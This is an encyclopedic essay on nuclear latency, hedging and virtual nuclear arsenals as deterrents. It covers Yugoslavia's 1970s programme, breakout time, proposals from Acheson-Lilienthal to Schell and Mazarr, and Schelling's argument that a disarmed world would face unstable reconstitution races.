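# Nuclear latency and virtual arsenals as a deterrent

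## The basic ideas of latency, hedging and deterrence

A country has nuclear latency when it has the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons but has not built any. Dozens of countries have it to some degree, mostly because the reactors, fuel plants and trained engineers of a civil nuclear industry supply much of what a weapons programme needs. Some governments have hoped that this capacity would also make them more secure. If rivals believe that attacking a country would push it into building the bomb, they may leave it alone, which gives the country some of the protection of a nuclear arsenal. Strategists call this weaponless deterrence, or latent nuclear deterrence. The idea is nearly as old as the bomb, and whether it works is still disputed.

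On 11 March 1977, General Ivan Kukoč, a senior commander in communist Yugoslavia, publicly tried to use his country's nuclear latency as a deterrent. He said that Yugoslavia's industry and laboratories could basically meet the needs of its armed forces. If anyone attacked, Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons and a third world war would follow. Whether this happened, he said, depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann, 2024) interprets his statement as a clear attempt to gain influence from a bomb Yugoslavia did not have.

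Koch (1997), in *Yugoslavia's Nuclear Legacy*, instead reads the interview as a protest, in which the general's condition was that the nuclear powers disarm and give up their monopoly, not that they refrain from attacking. Potter, Miljanic and Slaus (2000), in *Tito's Nuclear Legacy*, likewise tie the statement to the conduct of the nuclear "club". But The New York Review of Books reported at the time that a Yugoslav general thought his country might need nuclear weapons to stop a third world war, and Koch himself adds that some Yugoslav officers expected the bomb to deter the Soviet Union. The general probably meant his statement partly as a protest and partly as a deterrent. On either reading, he was telling foreign governments that Yugoslavia had no bomb but could get one, and that whether it did would depend on their behaviour.

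### Denial, punishment and assurance

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by changing what it expects to gain or lose. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail. France built the Maginot Line for this purpose in the 1930s, and Israel's Iron Dome does the same by intercepting rockets from Gaza. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack feasible but threatens the attacker with severe harm in return. When Iraqi troops massed near Kuwait in October 1994, the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, threatened a "horrendous price" for a second invasion. Nuclear weapons can be used for denial, by destroying an advancing army, but they serve mainly to threaten punishment, because they can wreck a city in minutes.

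Fuhrmann lists three requirements for a deterrent threat to succeed. The defender must be able to deny the challenger its goal or to hurt it. The challenger must see some chance that the defender will carry out the threat, though the chance can be small if the harm is great enough. And the challenger must believe that it will escape the harm by holding back. Theorists often leave this last requirement, called assurance, unstated. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also means "And if you stop I won't."

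A little arithmetic shows how the requirements fit together. Let B be what the challenger would gain by attacking, and C the cost to it of the punishment. Let p be the chance that the punishment comes if it attacks, and q the chance that the same harm comes even if it does not. Holding back is the better choice when

(p − q) × C > B.

Capability determines C, credibility raises p, and assurance keeps q low. Suppose C is 100, B is 20 and p is one half. If q is one tenth, the left side is 40, which exceeds B, so the challenger does not attack. If q rises to four tenths, the left side falls to 10 and the challenger attacks, even though the threat is as severe and credible as before. If the attack would wreck the defender's weapons programme, p can fall below q, and the threat then gives the challenger a reason to attack.

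States with finished weapons seldom have trouble with q, since few governments expect an unprovoked nuclear attack. Assurance is harder for a latent state, which can threaten to build a weapon, threaten to build one and then use it, or leave rivals unsure whether it already has one. In Fuhrmann's account, assurance can be a major obstacle when the state threatens only to build, because the rival may suspect that it will build the bomb anyway.

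In Yugoslavia's case the suspicion would have been correct. In June 1974, less than a month after India's first nuclear test, the army summoned the heads of the country's nuclear institutes and told them to use an enlarged civil power programme as cover for a weapons effort. This account comes from Potter and his colleagues Slaus, who attended the meeting, and Miljanic, who joined the programme in 1981. The Wilson Center's *Yugoslavia's Ambiguous Nuclear Policy in the 1960s and 1970s*, which draws on Yugoslav archives, also describes a government that promoted non-proliferation abroad while secretly breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons. So the general's implied promise was hollow. Yugoslavia did not acquire nuclear weapons because the programme had few resources and no urgency, and the leadership closed it in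 1987.

### Fissile material and breakout time

The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is usually getting fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. The physics of a simple weapon has been public for decades, and a competent arms industry can make most of the other parts, but fissile material requires special plants. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. An enrichment plant raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to about ninety per cent for weapons. The same machines can do both, which is why an enrichment plant for civil fuel worries neighbouring countries. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel while the reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically.

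Yugoslavia was far from a bomb in 1977, judging by its nuclear plants. Koch records that a laboratory-scale reprocessing line at Vinča, near Belgrade, ran from 1966 until 1977 or 1978, and officials admitted that it separated only a few grams of plutonium. He found little evidence that enrichment ever went beyond research. The spent fuel from the Vinča research reactor eventually contained about five kilograms of plutonium, but this would have had to be separated from the fuel before it could be used in a weapon. Imported material might have offered a shorter path. The Soviet Union supplied the reactor with uranium enriched to 80 per cent, and 48.2 kilograms of it remained unused at Vinča in the 1990s, under international inspection.

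Analysts often measure how close a country is to the bomb by its breakout time, which is how long it would need, once it decided to build a weapon, to produce enough fissile material for one. The figure is useful because it covers the hardest step and because outsiders can estimate it from the country's enrichment machines and stock of material. It doesn't include the time needed to turn the material into a weapon, which the Washington Institute notes is additional, or to find a way to deliver it. A country that already has enough separated plutonium therefore has a breakout time of zero even if it has no bomb. Breakout time also covers only one weapon, which may not deter a rival that has hundreds.

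Breakout time also assumes that a state uses known plants and decides at a definite time to break out. The Washington Institute distinguishes overt breakout from "sneak-out", in which a state makes the fissile material at an undeclared site, and "creep-out", in which it slowly builds up production at inspected sites until a quick breakout becomes easy. Outsiders cannot measure breakout time for a sneak-out, and a creep-out shortens breakout time before the state has decided to break out.

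Estimates of the total time needed to build a nuclear weapon vary, even for a country as open as Japan. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 1999 that Japan could have a crude device within a year. Fuhrmann reports that other analysts think two years is more reasonable, and some think less than six months. The political scientist Scott Sagan concluded in 2010 that any general measure of latency was "likely to be a chimera". Shaw (2022) cites this conclusion with some sympathy in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*.

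### From ready weapons to bare knowledge

There are many stages between a missile on alert and a country that merely knows the physics, and people who speak of "zero" nuclear weapons may mean quite different ones. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010), by a former American envoy on non-proliferation, lists half a dozen meanings, from weapons that exist but are not deployed to a world in which nobody wants them any more.

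A virtual nuclear arsenal is one that a state keeps as separate components or production capacity and could assemble within a known time. The term owes much to the strategist Michael Mazarr, who in 1997 pictured states storing missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads separately. His version is close to a deployed arsenal, because a warhead in storage is still a finished nuclear explosive. Latency begins at an earlier stage, when the state has no finished warhead.

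| What the state keeps | Work left before use | Virtual arsenal? | Latency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed weapons on alert | Give the order | No | No |
| Deployed weapons off alert | Restore readiness | No | No |
| Warheads in storage, apart from missiles | Join the two | Yes, in Mazarr's usage | No |
| Components only | Assemble warheads, then mount them | Yes | Yes |
| Fissile material only | Make the other parts, then assemble | Only with a plan and a known timetable | Yes |
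| Plants only | Produce fissile material, then all of the above | Only with a plan and a known timetable | Yes |
| Knowledge only | Build the plants first | No | Yes, in its weakest form |

The gaps between the rows are very unequal. In 1993 CIA director James Woolsey said that, for India and Pakistan, the difference between having assembled weapons and being able to assemble them within days was "a very small distinction". Ford quotes him but warns against applying the remark too broadly, because most latent states could not assemble a weapon in days. A country that has only the knowledge to build one may be years away, and its rivals will know that.

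States can also keep different parts of their forces at different levels of readiness. After the Cold War, the United States moved many deployed warheads into reserve. Under George W. Bush, and again under Barack Obama, it planned to shrink that reserve by relying more on factories that could make or refurbish warheads when needed. It had therefore already accepted that potential weapons could replace part of its arsenal, though it still kept thousands of real ones.

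### Hedging, and latency as a by-product

Nuclear latency can be unintended, whereas nuclear hedging is a deliberate policy of keeping the option to build weapons within reach without deciding to build them. Levite set out the concept in *Never Say Never Again* (2002) to help explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states forecast in the 1960s had not appeared. The article's abstract, which the Rising Powers Initiative reproduces, defines hedging as a national strategy between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback. Levite credited the United States above all for creating a climate in which states chose restraint, but he expected that some might abandon that restraint if circumstances changed.

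The political scientist Vipin Narang has since divided the category further. Narang (2017), *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, treats hedging as one of four strategies, alongside sprinting for the bomb, hiding the effort, and pursuing it under a great power's protection. *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) argues that hedgers have chosen not to try to build weapons yet, rather than tried and failed, and that their reasons differ. Shaw explains that the scheme depends on the answers to a few questions about each state.

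If a state faces no acute threat, Narang expects technical hedging, in which it acquires useful technology and its position is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". If it faces such a threat but has a formal guarantee from a great power, he expects insurance hedging, in which it signals that it will build weapons under stated conditions, usually the loss of its protector. A threatened state with no guarantee is a hard hedger as long as it lacks domestic consensus for the bomb, and begins active pursuit once that consensus forms. MIT News gives Argentina and Brazil as Narang's examples of technical hedgers, Japan and Germany as insurance hedgers, and Sweden and Switzerland as hard hedgers.

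These distinctions depend on a state's intentions, which are hard to observe. By Narang's definitions, Yugoslavia in 1977 was closer to a hider, since its leaders had secretly decided to develop weapons, but from outside it looked like a hedger. Twenty years later, Koch still could not establish from open sources that there had been a serious weapons programme. The participants' account appeared only in 2000. The case supports Levite's (2019) warning that research on nuclear reversal depends on good primary data.

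Ford makes a related distinction based on purpose. A "Tier Two" virtual arsenal is one that a state possesses incidentally, because it owns certain civil nuclear technology. "Tier One" is the same kind of capacity maintained as deliberate policy, and Ford is thinking chiefly of today's nuclear powers after they have given up their weapons. Tier Two arsenals are common. Ford cites a 1997 count of perhaps 40 countries technically able to build nuclear weapons and 22 possessing or controlling separated plutonium. But nobody has organised that capacity for speed, trained weapon designers to use it or protected it against attack, all of which a government would have to do to rely on it in a crisis. The categories can also blur without any new construction. Japan's nuclear industry generates electricity, but Satoshi Morimoto, while he was defence minister, called it a "latent deterrent".

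### One latent state, or a world of them

The phrase "weaponless deterrence" covers two different situations. In the first, a single latent state such as Japan or Iran faces rivals that have nuclear weapons. In the second, all the nuclear powers have dismantled their arsenals and each relies on its ability to rebuild, as the disarmament writer Jonathan Schell proposed in 1984 and Mazarr proposed in a later version. Fuhrmann observes that most of the debate has concerned the second situation. Historical evidence can come only from the first, because the nuclear powers have never all disarmed.

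Arguments about latency in a disarmed world do not always apply to a lone latent state, or vice versa. Critics often object that a bomb a state could build deters less than a bomb it has. This is a serious objection in a disarmed world, where latency would have to replace working arsenals as the deterrent. It hardly matters for a lone latent state, because the alternative may be no nuclear deterrent of its own, and even a weak one could be worth having.

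The remedy for cheating differs too. If one power in a disarmed world starts to rebuild its arsenal, the others can do the same, so the cheat may gain little. A lone latent state has no such balance to restore, because its rival was armed from the start. Disarmed powers may race to rebuild, since the first to finish would hold a monopoly for a while. An armed rival has no need to race, but it has a motive to bomb the latent state's plants before they produce anything, and it can do so with its own arsenal in reserve. Proof that disarmed powers are unlikely to race would therefore offer Iran little reassurance. Japan's neighbours must reckon with an American guarantee, so their caution is poor evidence of how the United States and Russia would behave if neither had nuclear weapons.

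## The case for deterrence among states without assembled weapons

If every nuclear power dismantled its weapons under a treaty, one government might start building them again while the others had none. There is no world government with its own police that might stop it, and few states want one. Supporters of virtual arsenals expect that the other powers' ability to rebuild would discourage cheating. American officials made a version of this argument within eight months of Hiroshima.

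### Matched seizure

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, appointed a board of consultants to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) rejected both a simple ban on atomic weapons and a ban policed only by inspectors. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority conduct every dangerous activity itself, from mining uranium to making fissile material and studying explosives. Nations could do the safer work under licence.

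Under the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority's plants would stand on the territory of individual countries, which could seize them. The consultants did not believe that the Authority could prevent this by force, and wrote that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". They therefore wanted the Authority's charter to distribute plants and stockpiles among nations in a strategic balance. If one nation seized the plants on its territory, other nations would have similar plants on theirs and need not fall behind, which the consultants called "the real protection".

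In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States. The consultants admitted that other countries had no security against atomic attack except America's peaceful intentions, or whatever protection their own secret programmes might give them. Comparable plants elsewhere would reduce the temptation to start such programmes. The plan therefore relied on spreading dangerous technology, which most later non-proliferation policy has tried to prevent.

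The plan also relied on time and clear warning. The consultants estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence the outcome of a war. They wanted stockpiles to be small and, where practicable, in forms unsuitable for bombs, so that nobody could shorten that delay much. The warning would be clear because only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium or run a separation plant, so any nation that did either would be in breach whatever its purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that it is far easier to spot an operation that should not exist at all than to tell whether someone is misusing a lawful one.

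Ford traces the idea of virtual arsenals back to this plan. The consultants expected an offender to gain no lasting advantage and did not threaten it with destruction, so the plan works a little differently from the deterrent threats in the previous section. In terms of the earlier inequality, it lowers B, the gain from breaking the rules, and does not depend on a large C.

The balance would have taken years to create. Until then the main plants would still be in the United States, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that a breakdown would leave their country "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Soviet readers could draw the same conclusion but would find it less reassuring. The United States proposed a version of the scheme to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, which failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and strategists largely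 forgot about matched seizure.

### Kahn's penalty for cheating

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn revived part of the idea in 1960. He was interested in the mobilization base, the industry and preparations that let a country expand its forces quickly. He suggested that it might be as valuable under an arms control agreement as in wartime, because a country that could respond quickly to cheating could accept a treaty it could not police perfectly.

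Kahn developed the point in a book published in 1984, the year after his death. A Soviet government considering breaking a treaty would have to take into account how much American factories could produce. It might gain a short lead, but it would then face a faster arms race against a richer opponent. Ford quotes Kahn's judgement that an effective mobilization base would make this penalty "very credible" to Soviet leaders.

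Kahn was writing about limits on existing arsenals. Both sides would still have had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a few hundred illegal ones could not have given either a monopoly, and the side that was cheated could have taken its time rebuilding while its existing weapons protected it. If neither side had assembled weapons, the cheated side would not have that protection, and Kahn was among those who doubted that the reasoning would hold in that case.

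### Schell's argument

Jonathan Schell opposed nuclear weapons and described the consequences of nuclear war in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). In the Library of America interview *Martin J. Sherwin*, the historian recalls the complaint that the book gave no roadmap to abolition. Schell replied with *The Abolition* (1984). He thought earlier disarmament plans had failed because they required a world government. His plan would abolish the weapons but keep deterrence. As Ford reports, states would sign an abolition agreement that still allowed "considerable preparations for the manufacture of nuclear arms", and would stay at a defined level of readiness to rearm.

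The argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons.
2. If one state uses that knowledge to rearm, the states it threatens will rearm too.
3. Once they have done so, each side can again destroy the other.
4. Leaders can foresee all this before anyone starts.
5. No government can therefore expect to gain by rearming.

The least controversial part of the argument is the technical claim that knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons will last. Opponents of disarmament had long used this claim, since it means that a state that cheats can always rebuild its weapons. Schell pointed out that its victims can rebuild theirs too. He wrote that the knowledge was "just the thing that would make abolition possible".

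The claim that the victims will match a violator by building their own weapons rests on both technical and psychological assumptions. The victims need working plants and a way to detect the violation. They also need the will to act, perhaps on unclear evidence and while some of their citizens still hope for a diplomatic settlement. Whether matching the violator restores mutual vulnerability is mostly a technical question, because it depends on whether the new weapons can survive an attack and reach their targets.

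The claim about foresight concerns only what leaders believe, and they can be wrong. A leader who thinks the other powers are slow or divided may go ahead even if they would respond within weeks. Slow and divided powers may also deter a leader who thinks they are quick and united.

Schell's conclusion also needs a premise that is not on the list, which is that the violator cannot do anything decisive before the others catch up. Suppose that the violator needs v weeks to build a usable force. The other powers notice after d weeks and then need r weeks to build their own. The violator has a monopoly for

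d + r − v weeks.

If everyone is equally ready, r equals v and the monopoly lasts d weeks, the time the violation went unnoticed. If a force takes eight weeks to build and the others notice after three, the violator is the only state with weapons for three weeks. If the others have let their plants decay and now need twenty weeks, its monopoly lasts fifteen. This is a good reason for a treaty to regulate readiness, as Schell wanted, rather than leave it to each government. The 1946 plan would have kept any monopoly short, because a seizure is visible at once, which keeps d close to zero, and similar plants keep r close to v.

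Schell's case depends on how much harm a violator could do in three weeks, which the formula does not specify. The case is strong if the violator could do very little, and much weaker if it could use its first few bombs to destroy the other powers' factories. Ford (2010) observes in *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?* that missile defences could protect the victims while they rearm, although the violator's own defences would have the opposite effect.

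Schell summed up his system by writing that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." In other words, deterrence would continue at each lower level of preparation. But a factory on standby may be able to produce weapons in weeks, whereas a country with only the equations might need years. Such a country can deter a rival only if the rival has nothing more advanced, and someone has to verify that.

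Verification would also be harder than under the 1946 plan. Lilienthal's consultants wanted to ban all national plants of the dangerous kind, so that the existence of one would reveal a violation. Under Schell's proposal, states could lawfully prepare to make weapons, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted preparations from prohibited ones.

### From virtual abolition to virtual arsenals

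After the Cold War, defence analysts took up the idea for more modest purposes. In an unpublished 1990 paper, the consultants Ted Gold and Rich Wagner proposed "virtual deployment", in which a government would develop a weapon until it was a known interval from deployment and then hold it there. They expected rivals to take account of such a weapon long before it existed, and thought the United States could therefore manage with smaller standing forces. Their paper was about armaments in general, though they noted that some countries already seemed to run their nuclear research this way.

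Three years later, Marc Dean Millot, Roger Molander and Peter Wilson applied similar thinking to nuclear weapons in a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force. One of their scenarios was the "virtual abolition" of nuclear arsenals, enforced by an intrusive international inspection system. The name is misleading, because the nuclear powers would have kept a small number of weapons to deter nuclear attacks on their homelands and relied on production capacity for the rest of their security. Ford writes that Molander and Wilson explained elsewhere that the major powers would plan to rebuild many hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months.

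Because the RAND scheme leaves states with a few weapons, a state that secretly built twenty bombs would not have a monopoly. The scheme thus avoids the most dangerous period in Schell's, but it does not abolish nuclear weapons. Its proponents also admitted that its costs, benefits and risks were "terra incognita".

Mazarr first proposed his separately stored arsenals in the journal *Survival* in 1995, and edited a volume on them in 1997. He wanted no nuclear weapon to be ready for use from day to day. In a passage Ford quotes, he argued that the nuclear powers could still threaten to reassemble a few dozen weapons in days or weeks, and that this threat would serve some of the same purposes as their present forces.

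| Proposal | What states would keep | Time to rebuild | Finished weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal, 1946 | Internationally owned plants on their soil | A year or more for a militarily important number | None in national hands |
| Kahn, 1960 and 1984 | Limited arsenals, and industry to enlarge them | Fast enough to make cheating unprofitable | Yes |
| Schell, 1984 | Regulated preparations to manufacture weapons | Depends on the agreed readiness | None |
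| RAND, 1993 | A small arsenal and large production capacity | Months, for hundreds or up to two thousand | A few |
| Mazarr, 1997 | Missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads, stored apart | Days or weeks, for a few dozen | Warheads, but not on missiles |

Schell and Mazarr, who are often mentioned together, make quite different proposals. Under Schell's, states would have no nuclear weapons and would have to manufacture them, while under Mazarr's they would keep the parts, including warheads, and would only have to reassemble them. A threat to reassemble a tested weapon is easier to believe than a threat to manufacture one, so Mazarr's version probably deters more. It would also change existing arsenals much less. Ford places virtual arsenals on the same scale as de-alerting, which makes deployed weapons slower to launch, and Mazarr's proposal is near the de-alerting end.

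The speed that makes Mazarr's version credible also reduces the warning other states get. In the earlier example, they notice a violation after three weeks. If the violator needs eight weeks to build its force, they have five weeks to protest, threaten and start building. If it needs only one week, it finished two weeks before they noticed. But inspectors at a warhead store might see within a day that someone had removed the contents, while they could miss a hidden factory for months. Which version is safer depends on how well the inspectors can do their job.

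### The claimed benefits

The simplest benefit is that a missile without a warhead cannot start a nuclear war by mistake. In *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) describe several ways ordinary nuclear deterrence could fail, including false warnings from intelligence agencies and the use of conventional weapons that an enemy mistakes for nuclear ones. They cite an estimate that even eighteen relatively low-yield weapons, used mainly against military targets in Northeast Asia, could kill 2.1 million people within a few weeks. They think it is too much to expect deterrence to work without fail for another eighty years. However, they see little political hope for abolition at present, so their immediate advice is to stabilise the competition between armed states.

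Virtual arsenals would also give leaders time to deliberate. A government can stop rebuilding its weapons halfway, but it cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch. During the days or weeks that rebuilding takes, it may discover that the alarm was false, or its opponent may offer terms. This benefit grows with the delay, so Schell's version would provide more of it than Mazarr's. An arsenal that could be rebuilt fast enough to satisfy every military planner would provide hardly any.

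Mazarr also hoped to push nuclear weapons to the margins of world politics. A president cannot put unassembled weapons on alert to show resolve in an unrelated dispute. He would first have to order their assembly, a conspicuous and alarming step that others could copy. Schell likewise thought his system would keep the doctrine of deterrence while greatly reducing, but not removing, its most terrifying features.

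For Schell, the main attraction of this form of deterrence was that it did not require a world government. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, he says that each nation would comply with abolition, without a world police force to enforce it, because it knew that a breakdown would be to no one's advantage. He returned to the problem 25 years later in *The Power of Abolition* (2009), where he considers what would happen if Russia broke an abolition agreement and concludes that other countries could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms. Sanctions or even military force might work against a small state, but the capacity to rebuild may be the only remedy against a great power.

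Some of the benefits don't require abolition. A government that trusts its factories to build replacements may agree to deeper cuts in the weapons it has, and the United States has already applied this reasoning to its reserve warheads. Ford, then an envoy for the Bush administration, went further in 2007 when he told a conference in Nagasaki that in a world without nuclear weapons, deterring breakout might have to rely partly on the ability to rebuild them. He recalls that this apparently surprised disarmament activists.

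Another argument is that the world will have virtual arsenals whether or not anyone wants them. Countries with advanced nuclear industries will be able to build weapons after abolition, as many can today. Achilles Zaluar, a contributor to a 2009 debate on abolition, called the spread of such capacity inevitable. If he was right, the choice is between capacity that a treaty regulates and capacity that accumulates unevenly, with no agreed limits. This seems a good argument for regulation, but it does not show that the capacity will deter anyone.

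### Objections from supporters of disarmament

Some of the earliest criticism came from people who shared Schell's aim. McFarlane (1984), in *The Abolition*, a review of the book for a peace movement newspaper, complained that Schell's plan continued the policy of deterrence and suited the maps that military planners already used. Schell would hardly have denied the first point, since he had called his agreement an extension of deterrence. They disagreed over whether the problem was deterrence itself or only the weapons. The review in The New York Review of Books objected to his wish to freeze the political status quo, asking whose status quo it was and who would preserve it.

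George Perkovich and James Acton, whose essay opened the 2009 debate, also reported that some activists thought virtual arsenals could undermine the principle of nuclear equality. If the few countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons dismantled them but kept trained designers and standby plants, the old hierarchy would survive in a new form. Schell's plan could avoid this if it allowed every country the same readiness, but then many more countries would be preparing to build the bomb.

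The German political scientist Harald Müller made the most thorough objection, arguing that virtual arsenals are a bad idea as the permanent endpoint of disarmament. They would encourage people to keep thinking that nuclear war was possible at any time. They would also maintain a class of "arsenal-keepers", institutions whose budgets and careers depended on the capacity to rebuild, and which would therefore resist abolishing it. Müller feared that this precarious halfway position could undo the whole effort to rid the world of nuclear weapons. As Ford reports, he would accept virtual arsenals at best as "a transitory stage on the way to a more genuine zero".

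This is a hard problem for Schell's argument, which depends on people keeping the virtual arsenal ready. Their work sustains the lobby Müller describes, but if nobody maintains the plants or trains the engineers, r grows and a cheat can expect a longer monopoly. Müller's own position also has a difficulty, because a state that gives up its standby capacity on the way to genuine zero must trust that no other state has secretly kept some, and virtual arsenals were supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

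By 2009 Schell had moved some way towards Müller. He still held that nobody could entirely erase nations' latent capacity, but he now wanted the effort to continue after the last weapon was gone, with steps "below zero" to strengthen the new order. It would end with a legal ban that made mere possession of a nuclear weapon a crime against humanity. He also put much more weight on political will. He believed that a group of nuclear powers that had all resolved to disarm would put irresistible pressure on anyone who held out.

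Ford notes that analysts disagree over whether politics must change before virtual arsenals could be stable. Some believe the great powers would first have to trust each other far more than they do now. In that case, as Ford puts it, the problem may solve itself, since powers that trusted each other would have less reason to fear a sudden breakout. Others reply that the purpose of the idea was to abolish nuclear weapons among states that do not trust each other.

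Perkovich and colleagues put politics first, though they think political improvement and military restraint can reinforce each other. They call their abolition option "disarmed competition", which suggests they expect the rivalry to outlast the weapons. They also quote the former American senator Sam Nunn, who counts how to stop anyone from remaking nuclear weapons in a crisis among the unsolved problems of abolition. When Schell wrote *The Abolition*, the first requirement was an agreement between two superpowers. A treaty would now need the agreement of nine nuclear-armed states, some of which want the bomb for protection against stronger conventional forces. Pakistan would have to consider whether the capacity to rearm could protect it from an Indian invasion as well as an Indian bomb. Schell believed it could, since he described that capacity as the final guarantor of nations' safety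 against attack.

Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, points out that virtual abolition rests on the same "self-help" reasoning that people usually use to argue against disarmament. Realists hold that each state must look after its own security because no higher authority will, and they normally conclude that states should keep their weapons. Virtual abolition starts from the same premise but has each state rely on its own capacity to rebuild its weapons. This makes the idea harder for realists to dismiss than an appeal to world government, but it also means that the idea has to work among frightened and suspicious governments.

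Acton therefore asks under what conditions states would have minimal incentives to rearm out of fear that an adversary might. This is a stricter test than Schell's. He argued that no government could expect to gain by rearming, but one that expects no gain may still start rebuilding for fear of finishing last.

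## The case that such a world would be unstable

Thomas Schelling described this fear of finishing last long before Acton did, in a 1962 *Foreign Affairs* article called "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament". Like Schell, he started from the fact that people would still know how to build nuclear weapons. He wrote that nothing short of "universal brain surgery" could erase that memory, a line the political scientist Kenneth Waltz quotes in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* Schell thought this knowledge would make abolition possible, but Schelling expected it to make every crisis more dangerous.

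After Henry Kissinger and three other former American officials revived the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons, Schelling (2009) returned to the subject in *A world without nuclear weapons?* He complained that their supporters never explained why such a world would be safer than one with some nuclear weapons, and he had found no discussion of what would happen in a major war.

Schelling thought that having the bomb should be understood as a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and by when. He compared this to Switzerland, which he said does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States took about five years to build its first two nuclear weapons. India, which had already built some, might need only a few weeks to build them again. On this view, abolition lengthens every country's schedule, but some schedules will still be shorter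 than others.

### How a reconstitution race could unfold

Strategists call rebuilding nuclear weapons "reconstitution." Schelling argued that fear of finishing last could start a reconstitution race even among governments that would all prefer to stay disarmed.

The race to rearm would begin with a war, or with a crisis that looked likely to become one. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the Second World War ended. In a future war, nobody would need to invent them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) adds that the incentives to rearm first would be much greater than in the Second World War, when few people understood what nuclear weapons could do or knew how to make them.

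Each government would then have to guess what the others were doing. Even without evidence that a rival had started to rebuild, it would know that the rival could do so and had good reason to, and that a hidden effort might take weeks to detect. Schelling thought every "responsible government" would have to consider that the others would start rebuilding as soon as war seemed likely.

When a government suspects that its rival is rearming, the cautious response is to start too, because a government that waits for proof may finish last. The rival sees or expects these preparations and has the same reason to hurry. Schell relied on this matching response to deter cheating, but in Schelling's account it can happen when nobody has cheated, because each side responds to what it fears the other has done. It might also be less peaceful than Schell imagined, because governments that had announced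 they would promptly answer any rearmament might do so by rushing to get a weapon to use against the rival's nuclear plants.

The two sides are unlikely to finish at the same time. If they build equally fast but start three weeks apart, the first to start has a three-week monopoly on nuclear weapons. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), Schelling wrote that such differences could be decisive, because the side that believed it could get "a few dozen megatons" first would expect to dominate its opponent.

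Schelling listed several ways the winner could use its three-week lead, all of which, he wrote, would be "in the interest of self-defense". It could use its first weapons to disrupt the rival's rebuilding while making more, and demand surrender. It could threaten a nuclear attack unless the rival let in inspectors, or saboteurs, to find its laboratories and fissile material. It could also attack the enemy's leadership.

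Kahn had made a similar point in 1960. In a passage that Ford quotes, he imagined a disarmament agreement breaking down and one side gaining a large lead. That side might feel compelled to perform "a great public service" by stopping the arms race before a balance of terror returned, and the most reliable way to stop it would be to stop the opponent. Kahn later wrote of a "mobilization war", which a country could win without firing a shot by rearming so much faster than its rival that it could block the rival's diplomatic and military moves.

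A government might also attack before it had any nuclear weapons. *Arms and Influence* points out that high explosives, commandos or saboteurs could destroy nuclear plants. Schelling compared the plants to the king in chess, because each side would try above all to protect its own and destroy the other's. Such an attack is a preventive strike, because it is meant to stop the rival from getting a capability it does not yet have.

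Governments that foresaw this would prepare for it in peacetime. Schelling concluded that the result would be "a nervous world" in which the United States, Russia, Israel, China and perhaps a dozen other countries had "hair-trigger mobilization plans", regular drills and lists of targets in each other's territory.

He suggested that the rivals might avoid a monopoly by quickly negotiating a "rearmament agreement", under which each would build a small arsenal, just large enough to deter the others. The inspectors who had verified disarmament would then verify the limited rearmament. But the agreement would end abolition, and the rivals would have to negotiate it during the crisis that had frightened them.

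### When a first strike would pay

The winner's temptation to strike depends on what it could gain or lose by striking and on what it expects if it waits. The simple calculation below uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate this.

Let s be the chance that a strike destroys the rival's capacity to build weapons. If it succeeds, the attacker gains V. If it fails, the rival survives and retaliates, and the attacker loses C. Let W be the value of waiting, which is negative if waiting is dangerous. Striking is worth sV − (1 − s)C on average, so it pays when

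sV − (1 − s)C > W,

or, after rearranging, when

s > (W + C)/(V + C).

| Situation | V | C | W | A strike pays if s exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting seems fairly safe | 10 | 100 | −5 | 86% |
| Waiting seems very dangerous | 10 | 100 | −60 | 36% |
| Waiting seems fairly safe, and the attacker has good missile defences | 10 | 20 | −5 | 50% |

The first two rows differ only in how dangerous the attacker thinks waiting would be. Its weapons, target and possible gain are the same. A government that feels fairly safe will want to be almost certain of success before it strikes, while a frightened one may accept odds of little better than one in three.

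Much of this fear can come from the rival's fear. Suppose the only danger in waiting is that the rival will finish its own weapons and strike, an outcome worth −100. A government that puts the chance of this at 5 per cent has a W of −5, and one that puts it at 60 per cent has a W of −60. If s is 50 per cent, striking is worth −45 on average, which is better than waiting if the government puts the chance of being struck above 45 per cent.

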